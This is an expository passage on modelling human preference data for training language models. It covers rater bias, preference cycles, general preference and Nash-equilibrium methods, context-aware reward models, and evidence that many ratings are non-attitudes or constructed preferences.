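Where a true reward does exist, a developer can look for evidence beyond the votes, most directly by using questions with known answers. Developers already use these questions to catch careless raters, and can also use them to measure bias. Suppose raters compare long and short answers whose quality the developer has checked, and count each difference in quality as a gap of 1. If raters pick the long answer 69% of the time when it is better and 40% of the time when it is worse, the log-odds are 0.8 and −0.4. The default towards long answers is the midpoint of these two values, 0.2, and attention is half the distance between them, 0.6. The developer can then correct votes on other pairs, provided that raters treat those pairs in the same way. That is doubtful for the most important pairs, because answers that experts can check easily are probably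 also easier for raters to judge.

Response times are another possible source of information about the size of a gap. Xing analysed an existing experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 choices about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. The experimenters set the angles, so the true gap was known. A choice carried 0.33 bits of information about the signed gap but only 0.0001 bits about its size. Response time carried 0.035 bits about the size, with average times falling from 2.2 seconds for ties to 1.4 seconds for the largest gaps. The effect of the same gap on choices also varied sixfold between people. Because the task involved perception rather than preference, and every difference was in plain view, the experiment doesn't show that response times can distinguish close answers from answers with a hidden difference. A rater who overlooks an error might decide quickly and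 confidently.

The experiment also recorded where people looked. For the same gap, an extra second looking at one bar was associated with a 0.91 increase in the log-odds of choosing it, about as much as a full step in quality. This resembles a default, although people may look longer at a bar because they are already inclined to choose it.

A developer can also ask raters about the same pair in two modes. Jeon and colleagues give a formula for combining different types of feedback, in which each type has its own β and all of them depend on one reward. This works if the modes differ only in reliability. It can't explain why the rater in the three-answer example prefers S side by side but rates D higher when each answer is shown alone. The formula has no default, so one of the two results would have to be a chance error. Adding a default for each mode would explain the contradiction, but the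 number of unknowns would then grow faster than the data.

Two modes are more useful if the developer changes attention and leaves the default alone, for instance by giving raters more time. Subtracting Xing's equation for the low-attention mode from the one for the high-attention mode cancels the default:

change in log-odds = (increase in β) × Δ

The answer that gains votes is then the better one, even if it still loses. This inference depends on the default staying fixed. A new way of asking may also change which features raters give weight to, an effect psychologists call contingent weighting.

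### The three answers as bias

On the bias view, D gets a high rating because raters overlook the slip, so the comparison with S is the better measurement. The cycle is harder to explain, because varying attention can't produce it alone. Without defaults, the winner of each pair would have to be truly better, and true rewards can't form a cycle. At least one of the majority preferences must therefore come from a default.

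The votes don't reveal which one. Suppose neighbouring answers in the true ranking are 1 apart, only one pair has a default, and attention to that pair is 0.2. Attention to the other pairs can take whatever value fits. Each of these rankings then reproduces all three win rates:

| True ranking | Distorted pair | Default needed | Possible cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| S, D, M | M and S | 0.81 towards M | hedging looks careful |
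| D, M, S | S and D | 1.25 towards S | short answers are easier to read |
| M, S, D | D and M | 1.25 towards D | detail is impressive |

The ranking S, D, M requires the smallest default, but this is weak evidence for it because biases need not be small. Checking the facts helps more. If accuracy is the criterion, S is better than D, which rules out the ranking D, M, S. But checking the facts doesn't settle whether M's caution makes it better than S.

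To decide between the two remaining rankings, the developer could triple the rater's attention to M and S. S's win rate should rise from 40% to about 60% if S is truly best, while M's should rise from 60% to about 77% if M is. Both predictions assume that the rater remains just as drawn to hedging.

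## The view that cycles and context belong to the preference

The signal view accepts all three of the rater's majority choices among S, D and M, whereas the bias view holds that at least one must be a mistake. On the signal view, if people pick S over D, D over M and M over S, a model of their preferences should predict that cycle, and a developer who wants a ranking has to justify imposing one. Some researchers who take this view replace the reward with a model that scores pairs of answers. Others keep a reward but let it depend on who is asking and why.

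One practical argument for the view is that a reward fitted to a cycle depends on which pairs the developer happened to collect. Suppose raters compare two of the three pairs often and the third hardly ever. The reward then follows the two common pairs, and the ranking changes with the pair that is missing:

| Rare pair | Ranking the reward learns |
|---|---|
| M and S | S, D, M |
| S and D | D, M, S |
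| D and M | M, S, D |

The rater's preferences are the same in every row. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) therefore proposes training a model that takes both answers as input. Such a model can learn each pair's win rate separately, so its predictions depend much less on the mix of answers in the data.

### What a reward can express

Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, say that a reward captures a preference if, in every pair, it gives the higher number to the answer that most raters prefer. This is a weaker requirement than reproducing the win rates. They prove that, when no pair is tied, such a reward exists if and only if the majority preferences contain no cycle. The three-answer example has a cycle, so no reward can capture it. Without cycles or ties, the answers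 form a single ranking, and any reward that follows that order captures the preference. A developer can check for cycles by looking only at sets of three answers, since every longer cycle contains a cycle of three.

Rewards can't represent a preference cycle if the response with the higher reward must always be the majority choice. This negative result requires only that assumption, so replacing the Bradley–Terry formula with a more flexible link between rewards and choices won't help.

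Liu, Long and colleagues also prove that group cycles become almost certain as the number of answers grows, if three or more raters draw their rankings at random from a distribution that doesn't favour any answer too heavily. Real raters may agree far more than this assumes. A cycle among poor answers also does little harm to a developer who only wants the best answer.

### Comparing answers as vectors

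The most direct way to model pairs is to show a language model both answers and train it to predict which one the rater chose. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* that the prediction can change when the answers swap places in the prompt, and that the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of answers. Thirty answers make 435 pairs, whereas a reward model needs only thirty scores.

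Their general preference model avoids both problems by giving each answer a vector, a short list of numbers, in place of a single reward. In the simplest version the list has two entries. If A has the vector (a₁, a₂) and B has (b₁, b₂), the log-odds of choosing A over B are

a₁b₂ − a₂b₁

Swapping A and B reverses the sign, so a 70% chance for A always means a 30% chance for B. Mathematicians call this property skew-symmetry. If the second entry is 1 for every answer, the formula reduces to a₁ − b₁, which is the Bradley–Terry model. Once the second entry varies, the formula can also produce cycles. These vectors reproduce the three-answer example exactly:

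| Answer | Vector |
|---|---|
| S | (1, 0) |
| D | (0, 0.847) |
| M | (−1, −0.405) |

For S against D, the formula gives 1 × 0.847 − 0 × 0 = 0.847. For D against M, it gives 0 × (−0.405) − 0.847 × (−1) = 0.847. For M against S, it gives (−1) × 0 − (−0.405) × 1 = 0.405. Drawn as arrows from a common centre, the three vectors spread out around a circle. Each answer beats any answer less than half a turn anticlockwise from it, so each beats one of the others and loses to the other.

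Longer vectors allow more complicated patterns. The model applies the formula to each successive pair of entries and adds up the results. Zhang and colleagues prove that with enough entries, the model can match any table of log-odds. In their implementation, a language model takes the prompt and one answer and outputs the vector, while a separate component sets the weight of each pair of entries from the prompt alone. Training works as it does for a reward model, with the new score in place of the reward gap.

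On four small sets of cyclic preferences, the general preference model predicted every choice correctly, while a Bradley–Terry model predicted between 50% and 63% of them. No ranking can get more than two of the three choices right in a cycle of three, so even the best possible Bradley–Terry model would get only 67%.

These cycles, however, were an artefact of how the researchers built the data. They started from UltraFeedback, where an AI system had rated answers for honesty, helpfulness and other qualities, and looked for sets in which A beat B on honesty, B beat C on helpfulness and C beat A on honesty. Such sets can exist even if nobody has a cyclic preference. The test therefore shows that the model can learn a cycle, but not whether raters have cyclic preferences.

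A critic could say the same of many apparent cycles. In the three-answer example, the rater may be thinking about accuracy when comparing S with D, about detail when comparing D with M and about caution when comparing M with S. But a rater can produce a cycle without switching criteria by always choosing the option that wins on more of them, as the person comparing three flats did in the previous section. Zhang and colleagues also present examples from UltraFeedback that they consider cyclic without any change of criterion. The artefact objection is therefore about how often real cycles occur, which a later section discusses.

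The general preference model also did better on RewardBench, where average accuracy rose from 74.9% to 82.3% with a two-billion-parameter base model and from 90.6% to 91.9% with an eight-billion-parameter one. RewardBench marks one answer in each pair as correct and doesn't test for cycles. The gain on the small model may simply reflect the extra flexibility of a vector.

### Separating the ranking from the cycle

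The two-entry model can represent a cycle among S, D and M, but not together with an answer that beats all three. Such an answer would need all three vectors to lie within the half-turn ahead of it, and three vectors that fit within half a turn can't form a cycle. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, prove that four or more entries can represent some cycles together with an answer that beats everything in them. For any fixed number of entries, though, some cycles are too complicated to represent alongside such an answer.

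Their remedy is to add an ordinary reward to the score:

log-odds of A over B = r(A) − r(B) + cyclic term

An answer with a high enough reward then wins regardless of the cyclic term. The split comes from a result in game theory that any skew-symmetric table divides uniquely into a part that follows a ranking and a part that averages to zero for every answer. In the three-answer example, each answer's reward is its average log-odds against all three, counting zero against itself. That gives S a reward of 0.15, D a reward of 0 and M a reward of −0.15. The remaining cyclic term is 0.70 in favour of S over D, D over M and M over S. For M against S, the ranking part of −0.29 and the cyclic part of 0.70 add up to the observed 0.41.

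Huang and colleagues first tried the method on artificial data with a three-way cycle and a fourth answer that beat all three answers in the cycle. Their combined model and a general preference model with four entries both learned the dominant answer first and then the cycle. The combined model learned the dominant answer faster and ended with higher accuracy. A general preference model with two entries never learned the cycle.

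The gains on ordinary preference data were small. The table shows average accuracy on RewardBench 2, a harder test in which a model picks the best of four answers. Each method's score is for the better of two vector sizes.

| Method | Two-billion base model | Eight-billion base model |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 55.9% | 70.1% |
| General preference model | 56.4% | 70.1% |
| Reward plus cyclic term | 57.6% | 71.0% |

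The researchers highlight the part of the test where several answers are equally valid. The larger combined model scored 74.5% there against 73.5%, a difference of about one question. Design details mattered about as much as the cyclic term. In one version of the larger model, removing the limit on vector length raised the average from 70.7% to 71.3%.

In a trained model, the cyclic term also captured part of what the reward is supposed to measure, which is how well an answer does against the average opponent. The two separate cleanly only if the cyclic term's vectors average to zero across answers, and here they averaged about (0.13, −0.51). A developer therefore can't use the size of the cyclic term to measure how cyclic people's preferences are.

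### What to produce when no answer is best

Even with a model that correctly predicts which answer raters prefer in every pair, a developer still doesn't know which answer to give. A reward provides a goal, which is to make it as high as possible, but in a cycle every answer loses to another one.

Munos and colleagues treat the problem as a game between two language models. Each model answers the same prompt, and its payoff is the probability that a rater prefers its answer. The goal is a model that does as well as possible against its strongest opponent. Because the game is symmetric, raters prefer this model's answers at least half the time on average, whatever the opponent does. This solution is a Nash equilibrium, and the method is called Nash learning from human feedback. In *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024) reach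 the same solution from voting theory, where it is called the minimax winner.

The solution is often a mixture, meaning that the model picks its answer at random with fixed probabilities. For the three-answer example, assume no penalty for moving away from the starting model and call the probabilities s, d and m. S beats D by 20 points more than an even split and loses to M by 10, so it breaks even against the mixture when 0.2d = 0.1m. D loses to S by 20 points and beats M by 20, so it breaks even when s = m. The probabilities must add up to one, which gives S 0.4, D 0.2 and M 0.4. No single answer beats this mixture:

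| Answer | Win rate against the mixture |
|---|---|
| S | 0.4 × 50% + 0.2 × 70% + 0.4 × 40% = 50% |
| D | 0.4 × 30% + 0.2 × 50% + 0.4 × 70% = 50% |
| M | 0.4 × 60% + 0.2 × 30% + 0.4 × 50% = 50% |

Any other mixture also wins exactly half the time, since each of its parts does. By contrast, a model that always gave S would lose to M 60% of the time. M gets as large a share as S, even though it has the lowest average win rate of the three, because it beats S, which would otherwise make up the whole mixture.

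When a true reward exists, the equilibrium is the answer with the highest reward, so in principle the method does as well as maximizing that reward. Liu, Long and colleagues prove that, without ties, the equilibrium is a single answer exactly when one answer beats every other by a majority. Cycles among the other answers don't affect this. In one of their examples, three answers form a cycle and a fourth beats them with 53%, 52% and 51% of the vote, so the model always gives the fourth.

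The two goals can favour different answers even when there is no cycle. Liu, Long and colleagues imagine five raters and three answers, X, Y and Z. Two raters rank them X, Y, Z and three rank them Z, X, Y. Z beats each rival by three votes to two, so it is the equilibrium. A fitted reward scores X highest because X has the higher average win rate. They count this against the reward, but X is arguably the better compromise because no rater ranks it last, while two rank Z last.

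### Training by self-play

Training two models against each other is unstable and takes twice the memory. Swamy and colleagues prove that one model playing against itself is enough, because both sides of the game are the same. As *REBEL* (2024) summarises the procedure, the developer samples two or more answers from the current model, has a preference model compare each pair and uses each answer's win rate as its reward. The developer then updates the model and repeats.

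This reward changes as the model changes. Suppose the model gives S 80% of the time and D and M 10% each. S wins 51% of comparisons against that mix, D wins 36% and M wins 56%, so training makes M more common. As M spreads, D starts to win more often, and then S does again. The model can keep cycling like this, and Swamy and colleagues prove their guarantee only for the average of all the versions along the way. Munos and colleagues designed an algorithm whose final version converges, by comparing the current model's responses with those from a blend of itself and the starting model.

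Swamy and colleagues tested self-play on simulated control tasks. When they combined the preferences of several artificial groups into a cycle, self-play consistently found the mixture, while training on a reward model always settled on a single behaviour. When a true reward existed, self-play also needed fewer samples than training on a reward model.

The evidence from language models is harder to interpret. Zhang and colleagues trained an eight-billion-parameter model for three rounds with their own self-play method, using either a Bradley–Terry model or a general preference model as the judge. They then measured how often GPT-4 Turbo rated the trained model's answers above its own. The length-controlled version of this rate corrects for the advantage of longer answers.

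| Judge in training | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, 2 billion | 44.2% | 42.2% | 2,151 |
| General preference, 2 billion | 48.3% | 37.7% | 2,582 |
| Bradley–Terry, 8 billion | 38.6% | 40.4% | 1,969 |
| General preference, 8 billion | 41.5% | 39.0% | 3,249 |

The general preference model led to more wins at both sizes, but also to longer answers, and its advantage disappeared after the correction for length. Zhang and colleagues suggest that it may be better at recognising comprehensive answers, but it may just have rewarded length.

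Huang and colleagues got better results with a variant of the method in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts, their model won 46.8% of comparisons, against 42.1% for the general preference model and 40.9% for Bradley–Terry, all with two-billion-parameter judges. Their variant changes the weights during training. In the first round, the ranking part of the score counts double and the cyclic part doesn't count at all. By the third round, the weights are about 1.6 and 0.4. On another benchmark, this schedule added 1.75 points to the same preference model. Because the schedule reduces the weight of the cyclic part, the improvement is hard to credit to cycles.

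### Whom a random answer serves

The equilibrium protects a model against an opponent who picks answers to beat it. There is no such opponent when a user asks one question and sees one answer. In the example, that user has a one in five chance of getting D, which contains a factual slip. If the question has a correct answer, a developer has little reason to accept that risk.

Mixtures make more sense when people want different things. Swamy and colleagues give the case of two options, each preferred by half of the raters. A small error in the reward model makes it score one option higher, and the trained model then almost always picks that option, leaving half of the population dissatisfied. Munos and colleagues make a similar point with three nearly equal groups whose votes form a cycle. Whether one group is slightly smaller or slightly larger determines which of two answers the reward favours.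 The best model under the reward switches completely between them, whereas the equilibrium shifts by a few percentage points.

But a mixture can do worse than a fixed answer on any single occasion. Take the ten raters from the first section, four with the ranking S, D, M, three with D, M, S and three with M, S, D. Their pooled votes lead to the same equilibrium:

| Policy | Get their first choice | Get their last choice |
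|---|---|---|
| Always S | 40% | 30% |
| Mixture of S, D and M | 34% | 34% |

With the mixture, fewer people get what they most want and more get what they least want, but the same three people don't lose every time. That could matter for questions of opinion, or for a user who comes back often. But this is a claim about fairness, which the win rates alone don't establish, so a developer has to argue for it separately.

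### Trading around a cycle

The money-pump argument is a standard objection to cyclic preferences. Suppose someone has D but prefers S enough to pay a cent to swap. They then pay a cent to swap S for M and another to swap M for D. They now have what they started with and three cents less, and the trader can begin again. According to this argument, a person with cyclic preferences is irrational, and a machine built with such preferences is exploitable.

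Software that chooses answers one pair at a time does have this weakness. A program that replaces its draft whenever a new one wins the comparison could go from D to S to M and back to D endlessly. In a knockout contest decided by majority vote, whoever sets the order can also choose the result. If S meets D first and the winner meets M, M wins. If D and M meet first, S wins, and if M and S meet first, D wins.

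The argument bears much more on how a system should act than on how a developer should describe people. If raters do choose in a cycle, a model that leaves the cycle out will predict them badly, however irrational they are. The developer can use an accurate model of pairwise choices without letting the system make a series of trades around the cycle. For example, the system can sample once from the equilibrium mixture, which involves no sequence of swaps. A defender of a single ranking can still reply that people who noticed they were losing money would change one of their preferences, and that the model should learn the revised preferences. To find out which preference they would change, a developer would have to show raters their own cycles and ask.

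### Making the context an input

If a preference reverses because the situation differs, the developer can include the situation in the data. Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, argue that many comparisons of AI answers have no single right result. The better answer to a medical question may depend on whether the user is a doctor. When the prompt doesn't include this, each rater has to guess, which may help explain why two raters agree on only about 65% of pairs.

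One proposal is to predict preferences in two steps. The developer first specifies or infers a context, such as a user profile or a sentence about what matters, and a reward model then scores each answer given that context. For example, the model can score answer A above answer B for a doctor and reverse the order for a patient. The Bradley–Terry model still applies within each context, so this approach departs much less from standard reward modeling than a general preference model does.

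Pitis and colleagues prove that the total error in the predicted reward gap is at most the error the model would make with the right context plus the change in its prediction when it uses the wrong one. Suppose the user is a doctor, the true gap is 2, and the model predicts 1.5 for a doctor and −1 for a patient. With the right context, the error is 0.5. If the model assumes the user is a patient, the error is 0.5 + 2.5 = 3. More detailed contexts make the preference easier to predict but are harder to infer. In the extreme case where the context names the preferred answer, all the difficulty lies in inferring the context.

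Pitis and colleagues built datasets of deliberate preference reversals to test whether reward models use context. Each item has one prompt, two answers and two contexts that favour opposite answers. One prompt asks for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. One answer discusses nutrition and history, the other discusses economics, and the context shows which the user needs. Without the context, no model can do better than 50% accuracy. GPT-4 Turbo generated the items, and people who checked a sample of 100 agreed with at least 95% of the labels.

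The table gives accuracy for some of the models they tested, all from 2024. The context is a short criterion in one version of the data and, in the other, a scenario from which the model has to infer what matters.

| Model | Criterion | Scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral reward model, 7 billion | 86.7% | 74.9% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 90.1% | 74.8% |
| Llama 3 Instruct, 70 billion | 92.5% | 81.1% |
| Mistral reward model after training on reversals | 98.5% | 96.2% |

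The training data included thousands of items of the same kind, so the trained model's lead here is unsurprising. Its accuracy with context also rose on another team's dataset, from 67.9% before training to 78.7% after.

Other tests showed that models often disregard the context. Pitis and colleagues added an instruction to rate poor answers higher, so a model that followed it should have disagreed with most of the original votes. The Mistral reward model still agreed with 64.8% of votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare the answers of two chatbots. After training on reversals, it agreed with 51.8%, so even then it did not reverse its judgments.

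The gain on real human votes was much smaller than on the synthetic data. On Chatbot Arena, adding a context that GPT-4 inferred from the prompt and the two answers raised the trained model's accuracy only from 77.2% to 78.1%. Accuracy reached 90.9% when GPT-4 had also seen which answer the user chose, but a context written with that knowledge can reveal the choice. The practical problem is finding the context, and a user's earlier choices may help. In a test with five invented user profiles, the trained model correctly predicted 53% of choices without a profile, 80% with the true profile, and 76% with a profile that GPT-4 inferred from 32 earlier choices. GPT-4 also made the choices in this test, and real users may be less consistent.

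For the ten raters who disagree about S, D and M, a reward model given each user's group as context could give all ten their first choice, which no mixture can do. Context helps less with the single rater whose own choices form a cycle. If D looks worse next to S because S exposes the slip, then the relevant context is the other answer, and a reward that takes the other answer as an input is a general preference model again. The reversal between ratings and comparisons is easier to represent, because one model with the elicitation mode as an input can predict both that D gets the higher rating alone and that S wins side by side. The developer still has to decide which of the two predictions to train on.

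## The view that many ratings are not preferences

On the signal view, a developer whose ratings and comparisons disagree should predict both. The validity view starts from doubt that either one expresses a preference. Raters have to click something to finish the task, and a click looks the same in the data whether or not the rater cares about the result.

Ghafouri and colleagues model this with three hidden states. For each pair, the rater prefers A, prefers B or has no preference, but the response is always A or B. The developer can't infer the hidden state from one response, so has to ask again under different conditions. They conclude that the developer should test whether the rater has a preference before modelling it, because averaging out errors, correcting biases and fitting cycles all presuppose that one exists.

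### Answers without opinions

This view comes from research on voters. Interviewers asked the same Americans about the same policy issues in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical issue, about 65% took the same side in successive interviews, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The political scientist Philip Converse concluded in 1964 that many respondents had no opinion on the issue. Researchers use the term "non-attitudes" for answers given without a real opinion. People give them to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant.

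The 1956 and 1958 answers predicted the 1960 answers about equally well. If the unstable answers had come from people changing their minds, the 1958 answers should have predicted better, because less time had passed. The two years would predict equally well if one group never changed its mind and everyone else guessed each time. Half of the guessers would land on the same side twice by luck, so thirteen in twenty people doing so would mean that 30% held an opinion and 70% guessed. This two-group model fitted almost perfectly for a question about the role of government in housing and electric power, on which fewer than one person in five seemed to hold a real opinion. It fitted other issues less well. Converse also considered whether the questions were bad, but people who had raised an issue unprompted gave much more stable answers to the same question about it, so the question worked for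 people who cared about the issue.

The psychologist Paul Slovic described a different problem in 1995. People often have no ready-made ranking, so when asked, they build a judgment from whatever considerations come to mind. This constructed preference can reflect things the person cares about, but it also depends on the wording of the question. For instance, people choose differently when told that 90% of patients survive a treatment than when told that 10% die. Because the wording affects which considerations come to mind, each wording has its own average. A developer therefore can't just average over many occasions, as on the noise view, which would work if considerations came to mind purely at random.

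Non-attitudes need not harm a reward model. If 30% of raters have a preference, nine in ten of those prefer A, and the other 70% of raters guess at random, A wins 0.3 × 90% + 0.7 × 50% = 62% of the votes. The guesses act like the random flips of the noise view. But raters who don't care may lean towards whatever is easiest to see, such as length. If B is longer and 70% of the guessers pick the longer answer, A's share falls to 0.3 × 90% + 0.7 × 30% = 48%, so B wins even though most raters with a preference prefer A.

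### Four kinds of response

Ghafouri and colleagues sort responses into four types:

| Type | Typical sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The rater answers the same question differently at different times | Drop the response or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | The answer changes with equivalent wording | Improve the question and read the answer with caution |
| Measurement artefact | The answer makes no sense, such as a high score for an obvious failure | Fix the task or screen the raters |
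| Genuine preference | The answer stays the same over time and across wordings | Train on it |

Measurement artefacts also arise when raters understand the question differently. One rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third practical. Each can answer consistently, so repeating the question won't reveal the difference. The developer has to interview raters or compare how different groups respond to the same items. Otherwise, they may mistake a disagreement about a word for one about values, and train separate reward models for people who want the same thing.

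A defender of the noise view could reply that a richer model, with error rates for each rater and each item, would account for all of this. Ghafouri and colleagues answer that the types need different treatment, not just different amounts of noise, because a non-attitude contains no information about values, whereas a constructed preference contains some as long as the wording stays fixed.

### Searching for repeated questions

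In most preference datasets, a rater rarely judges the same thing twice. Ghafouri and colleagues therefore looked for near-duplicates in two datasets that contain some. In the first, *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), 1,500 people held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models and rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The researchers stored each rating as a score from 1 to 100 but didn't show participants the number. In the second, *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people rated the harmfulness of 150 prompts from 0 to 100.

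Ghafouri and colleagues used a language model to turn each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. On a scale where identical texts score 1, they counted two items as similar if they scored at least 0.9 in PRISM or 0.7 in PluriHarms, which has no exact repeats. They then compared each rater's scores for pairs of similar items and called a gap of 15 points or more inconsistent.

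| Dataset | Candidate pairs | Inconsistent |
|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 683 | 136 (19.9%) |
| PluriHarms | 673 | 240 (35.7%) |

Both rates depend heavily on what counts as a repeat. In a robustness check on a much wider pool of 43,933 PRISM pairs, with the same similarity threshold, 55% were inconsistent. In PluriHarms, some similar prompts differ in harm by design, because Li and colleagues had a language model write eleven versions of each starting prompt, from harmless to clearly harmful, and could keep two of them. The 673 candidate pairs come from only seven pairs of prompts, and Ghafouri and colleagues judged that four of the seven differ in harm. The 35.7% includes 106 cases in which a rater sensibly scored the more harmful prompt more than 15 points higher. Ghafouri and colleagues' stricter count of 78 cases, or 11.6%, includes only gaps above 30 points between equivalent prompts and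 gaps above 15 points where the less harmful prompt scored higher.

The three equivalent pairs are a better test of whether wording matters:

| Subject of the two prompts | Average harm scores | Raters more than 30 points apart |
|---|---|---|
| Public facts about a bank's executives | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5.0% |
| Finding weaknesses in an app | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Overriding a reactor's safety systems | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24.2% |

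One rater gave 100 to one reactor prompt and 0 to the other. Ghafouri and colleagues interpret all gaps above 30 points as constructed preferences. This is plausible for the reactor prompts, since the change of wording moved the average rating by 15 points. For the app prompts, large individual shifts in both directions nearly cancelled out, which random error would also produce.

### The 44 repeated items

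In PRISM, Ghafouri and colleagues could also look at exact repeats. Of the 136 inconsistent pairs, 65 had the same prompt and answer, and in 44 of those the answer also came from the same model. The scores in these 44 pairs differed by 35 points on average. The researchers classified each case by its content, the quality of the answer, the pattern of scores, whether criteria could conflict, and whether anyone could plausibly have a stable preference about it.

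| Type | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 (57%) | A polite reply to "Hello" scored 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 (32%) | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model scored 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artefact | 4 (9%) | A reply that only repeated the user's question scored 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 (2%) | A reply agreeing with a political statement scored 63 and 85 |

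These percentages don't show how common non-attitudes are. All 44 cases were selected because the scores differed by at least 15 points, so the sample leaves out every rater who gave the same item similar scores. The classification also involves judgment, as Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge. To support it, they note that all 18 cases with generic content, such as greetings and thanks, were classified as non-attitudes. But they had counted generic content as a sign of a non-attitude, so this pattern partly results from their own criteria.

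Some of the contradictions may have simpler causes. A rater may think a greeting is fine but not know where "fine" belongs on a scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect". Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that the slider adds noise within each person's scores. After the opening turn, their participants also rated two answers from the same model together, so some repeats may come from a single screen rather than two occasions. "You're welcome" may also deserve a different score after good advice than after bad. Ghafouri and colleagues respond to the objection that raters were just inattentive, and report that inconsistencies persist among those who pass attention checks. However, these are scores for single items, and most reward models learn from comparisons.

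### Strict and lenient raters

Ghafouri and colleagues report that inconsistent raters lower the average harm score. If these raters erred equally in both directions, they would only add noise to it. The researchers split the PluriHarms raters at the median of an inconsistency ratio, and the more consistent half rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average.

However, the ratio measures how much a rater's scores vary within a theme, such as privacy, not whether the rater contradicts themselves. It divides the variance of those scores by the variance expected for the same number of prompts drawn at random from all that rater's scores. Suppose one rater scores four prompts on a theme 90, 95, 100 and 100, and another scores them 20, 50, 80 and 100. If their scores on other themes vary equally, the first rater has the lower ratio and counts as more consistent. But the prompts were written to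 range from harmless to harmful, so the second rater may be better at telling them apart. The 13-point gap could therefore arise because strict raters give high scores to everything in a theme.

Ghafouri and colleagues also simulated panels of five raters, counting a prompt as harmful if most of the panel scored it above 50. They report that removing the inconsistent raters flips the majority label for 18.6% of prompts. In their detailed results, 17 of 150 labels (11.3%) flip when only the more consistent half votes, and 11 flip when only the less consistent half votes. The 18.6% figure appears to add the two. Even 11.3% would matter for a safety dataset, but a flipped label isn't necessarily a better one. Ghafouri and colleagues did not train a reward model and leave open whether filtering would improve one.

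### Swapped choices

A different kind of evidence comes from choice blindness, people's failure to notice that someone has replaced the option they chose. In the original experiment, people picked the more attractive of two faces and failed to notice 87% of swaps. *Aligning to Illusions* applies the method to AI answers. Fifty online workers each compared 20 pairs from Anthropic's dataset. After some choices, they had to explain their decision on a page that showed only the answer they had chosen. Four times per person, the page instead showed the rejected answer under a heading that labeled it as their choice.

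The workers failed to report 182 of the 200 swaps (91%), and 39 of the 50 workers missed all four of theirs. One worker chose an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, was then shown the other answer, which calls Lucifer a planet, and praised that answer's "specific and accurate information" about how bright Lucifer is.

This doesn't show that the workers had no preference when they chose. Someone can prefer one of two unfamiliar texts and a moment later forget which one it was, especially when the other is no longer on the screen. The explanations suggest that many did keep some memory of their choice:

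| What the explanation contained | Share of swaps |
|---|---|
| An explicit statement that this was the wrong answer | 9.0% |
| Reasons that fit the answer originally chosen | 34.5% |
| Reasons that fit the swapped answer | 21.0% |
| Only vague praise | 35.5% |

When the reasons favoured one answer, they fitted the original choice more often than the swapped one. Nine people who reported no swaps during the task described the manipulation in a questionnaire afterwards, so failing to report a swap didn't always mean failing to notice it. The swap also came after the vote, so a real developer would have recorded the original choice.

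The experiment is stronger evidence that raters' explanations are unreliable than that their preferences are unstable. A developer who asks raters to justify their votes, to catch careless votes, may get fluent reasons for choices the raters never made. To show that the preferences were unstable, an experimenter would have to present the same pairs again later. Earlier studies with faces and political attitudes found that swaps changed people's later choices and voting intentions, which fits the idea that preferences are constructed. *Aligning to Illusions* leaves a retest with AI answers to future work.

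### What to do with a doubtful pair

The cheapest remedy is to have raters judge some items twice. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items in between. For five raters who each judge 2,000 items at 50 cents per judgment, repeating 5% adds $250 to a $5,000 budget.

Repeating a comparison identifies raters who always guess, but it is a poor way to tell a weak preference from none. A rater who guesses agrees with their own earlier choice 50% of the time. The rater in the three-answer example picks S over D 70% of the time, and so agrees with an earlier choice 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time. For M and S, the agreement rate is 52%. A developer who drops every pair with low agreement would lose weak preferences along with non-attitudes. Counting the choices over many repeats is more informative, because a 70% win rate is much easier to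 distinguish from 50% than a 58% agreement rate is.

If answers change with the wording, the developer can fix the question. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend replacing broad terms such as "helpful" with specific criteria, adding an "unsure" option and leaving greetings out of preference data. To find which wordings change the answers, a developer can give different raters different versions of the same question. The versions must be equivalent, so "Is this response accurate?" can't be paired with "Is this response accurate and complete?", which adds a criterion.

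Downweighting multiplies a label's loss by a number between zero and one, so a label with weight 0.5 counts as half a vote. If all labels on a pair get the same weight, the win rate that best fits that pair doesn't change, even if the question was bad. Downweighting only limits the damage by reducing the pair's influence on what the model learns from features it shares with other pairs.

A developer can drop a pair from the training data, but the reward model will still score both answers based on what it learned from other pairs. The language model will then train on the difference between the scores as if raters had confirmed it. To leave the pair unranked, the developer needs a separate estimate of how reliable each difference is, and a training method that is more cautious where reliability is low.

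### Keeping only what survives every way of asking

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, give economists a rule for deciding which comparisons to leave open. They don't try to find a true preference behind conflicting choices. Under their rule, option X counts as better than option Y only if the person never chooses Y when X is available, whatever the other options and under every "ancillary condition". An ancillary condition is a feature, such as order, labelling or timing, that may affect the choice but shouldn't affect the evaluation.

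The rule can't produce a cycle, provided that the person has also faced each larger set of options. Suppose it did rank X above Y, Y above Z and Z above X. A person shown all three has to choose one. But each has another ranked above it, and under the rule a person never chooses an option when a higher-ranked one is available. The same argument works for longer cycles. Bernheim and Rangel also prove that their rule never ranks another available option above the one the person chose, and that any other rule with this property ranks fewer pairs of options.

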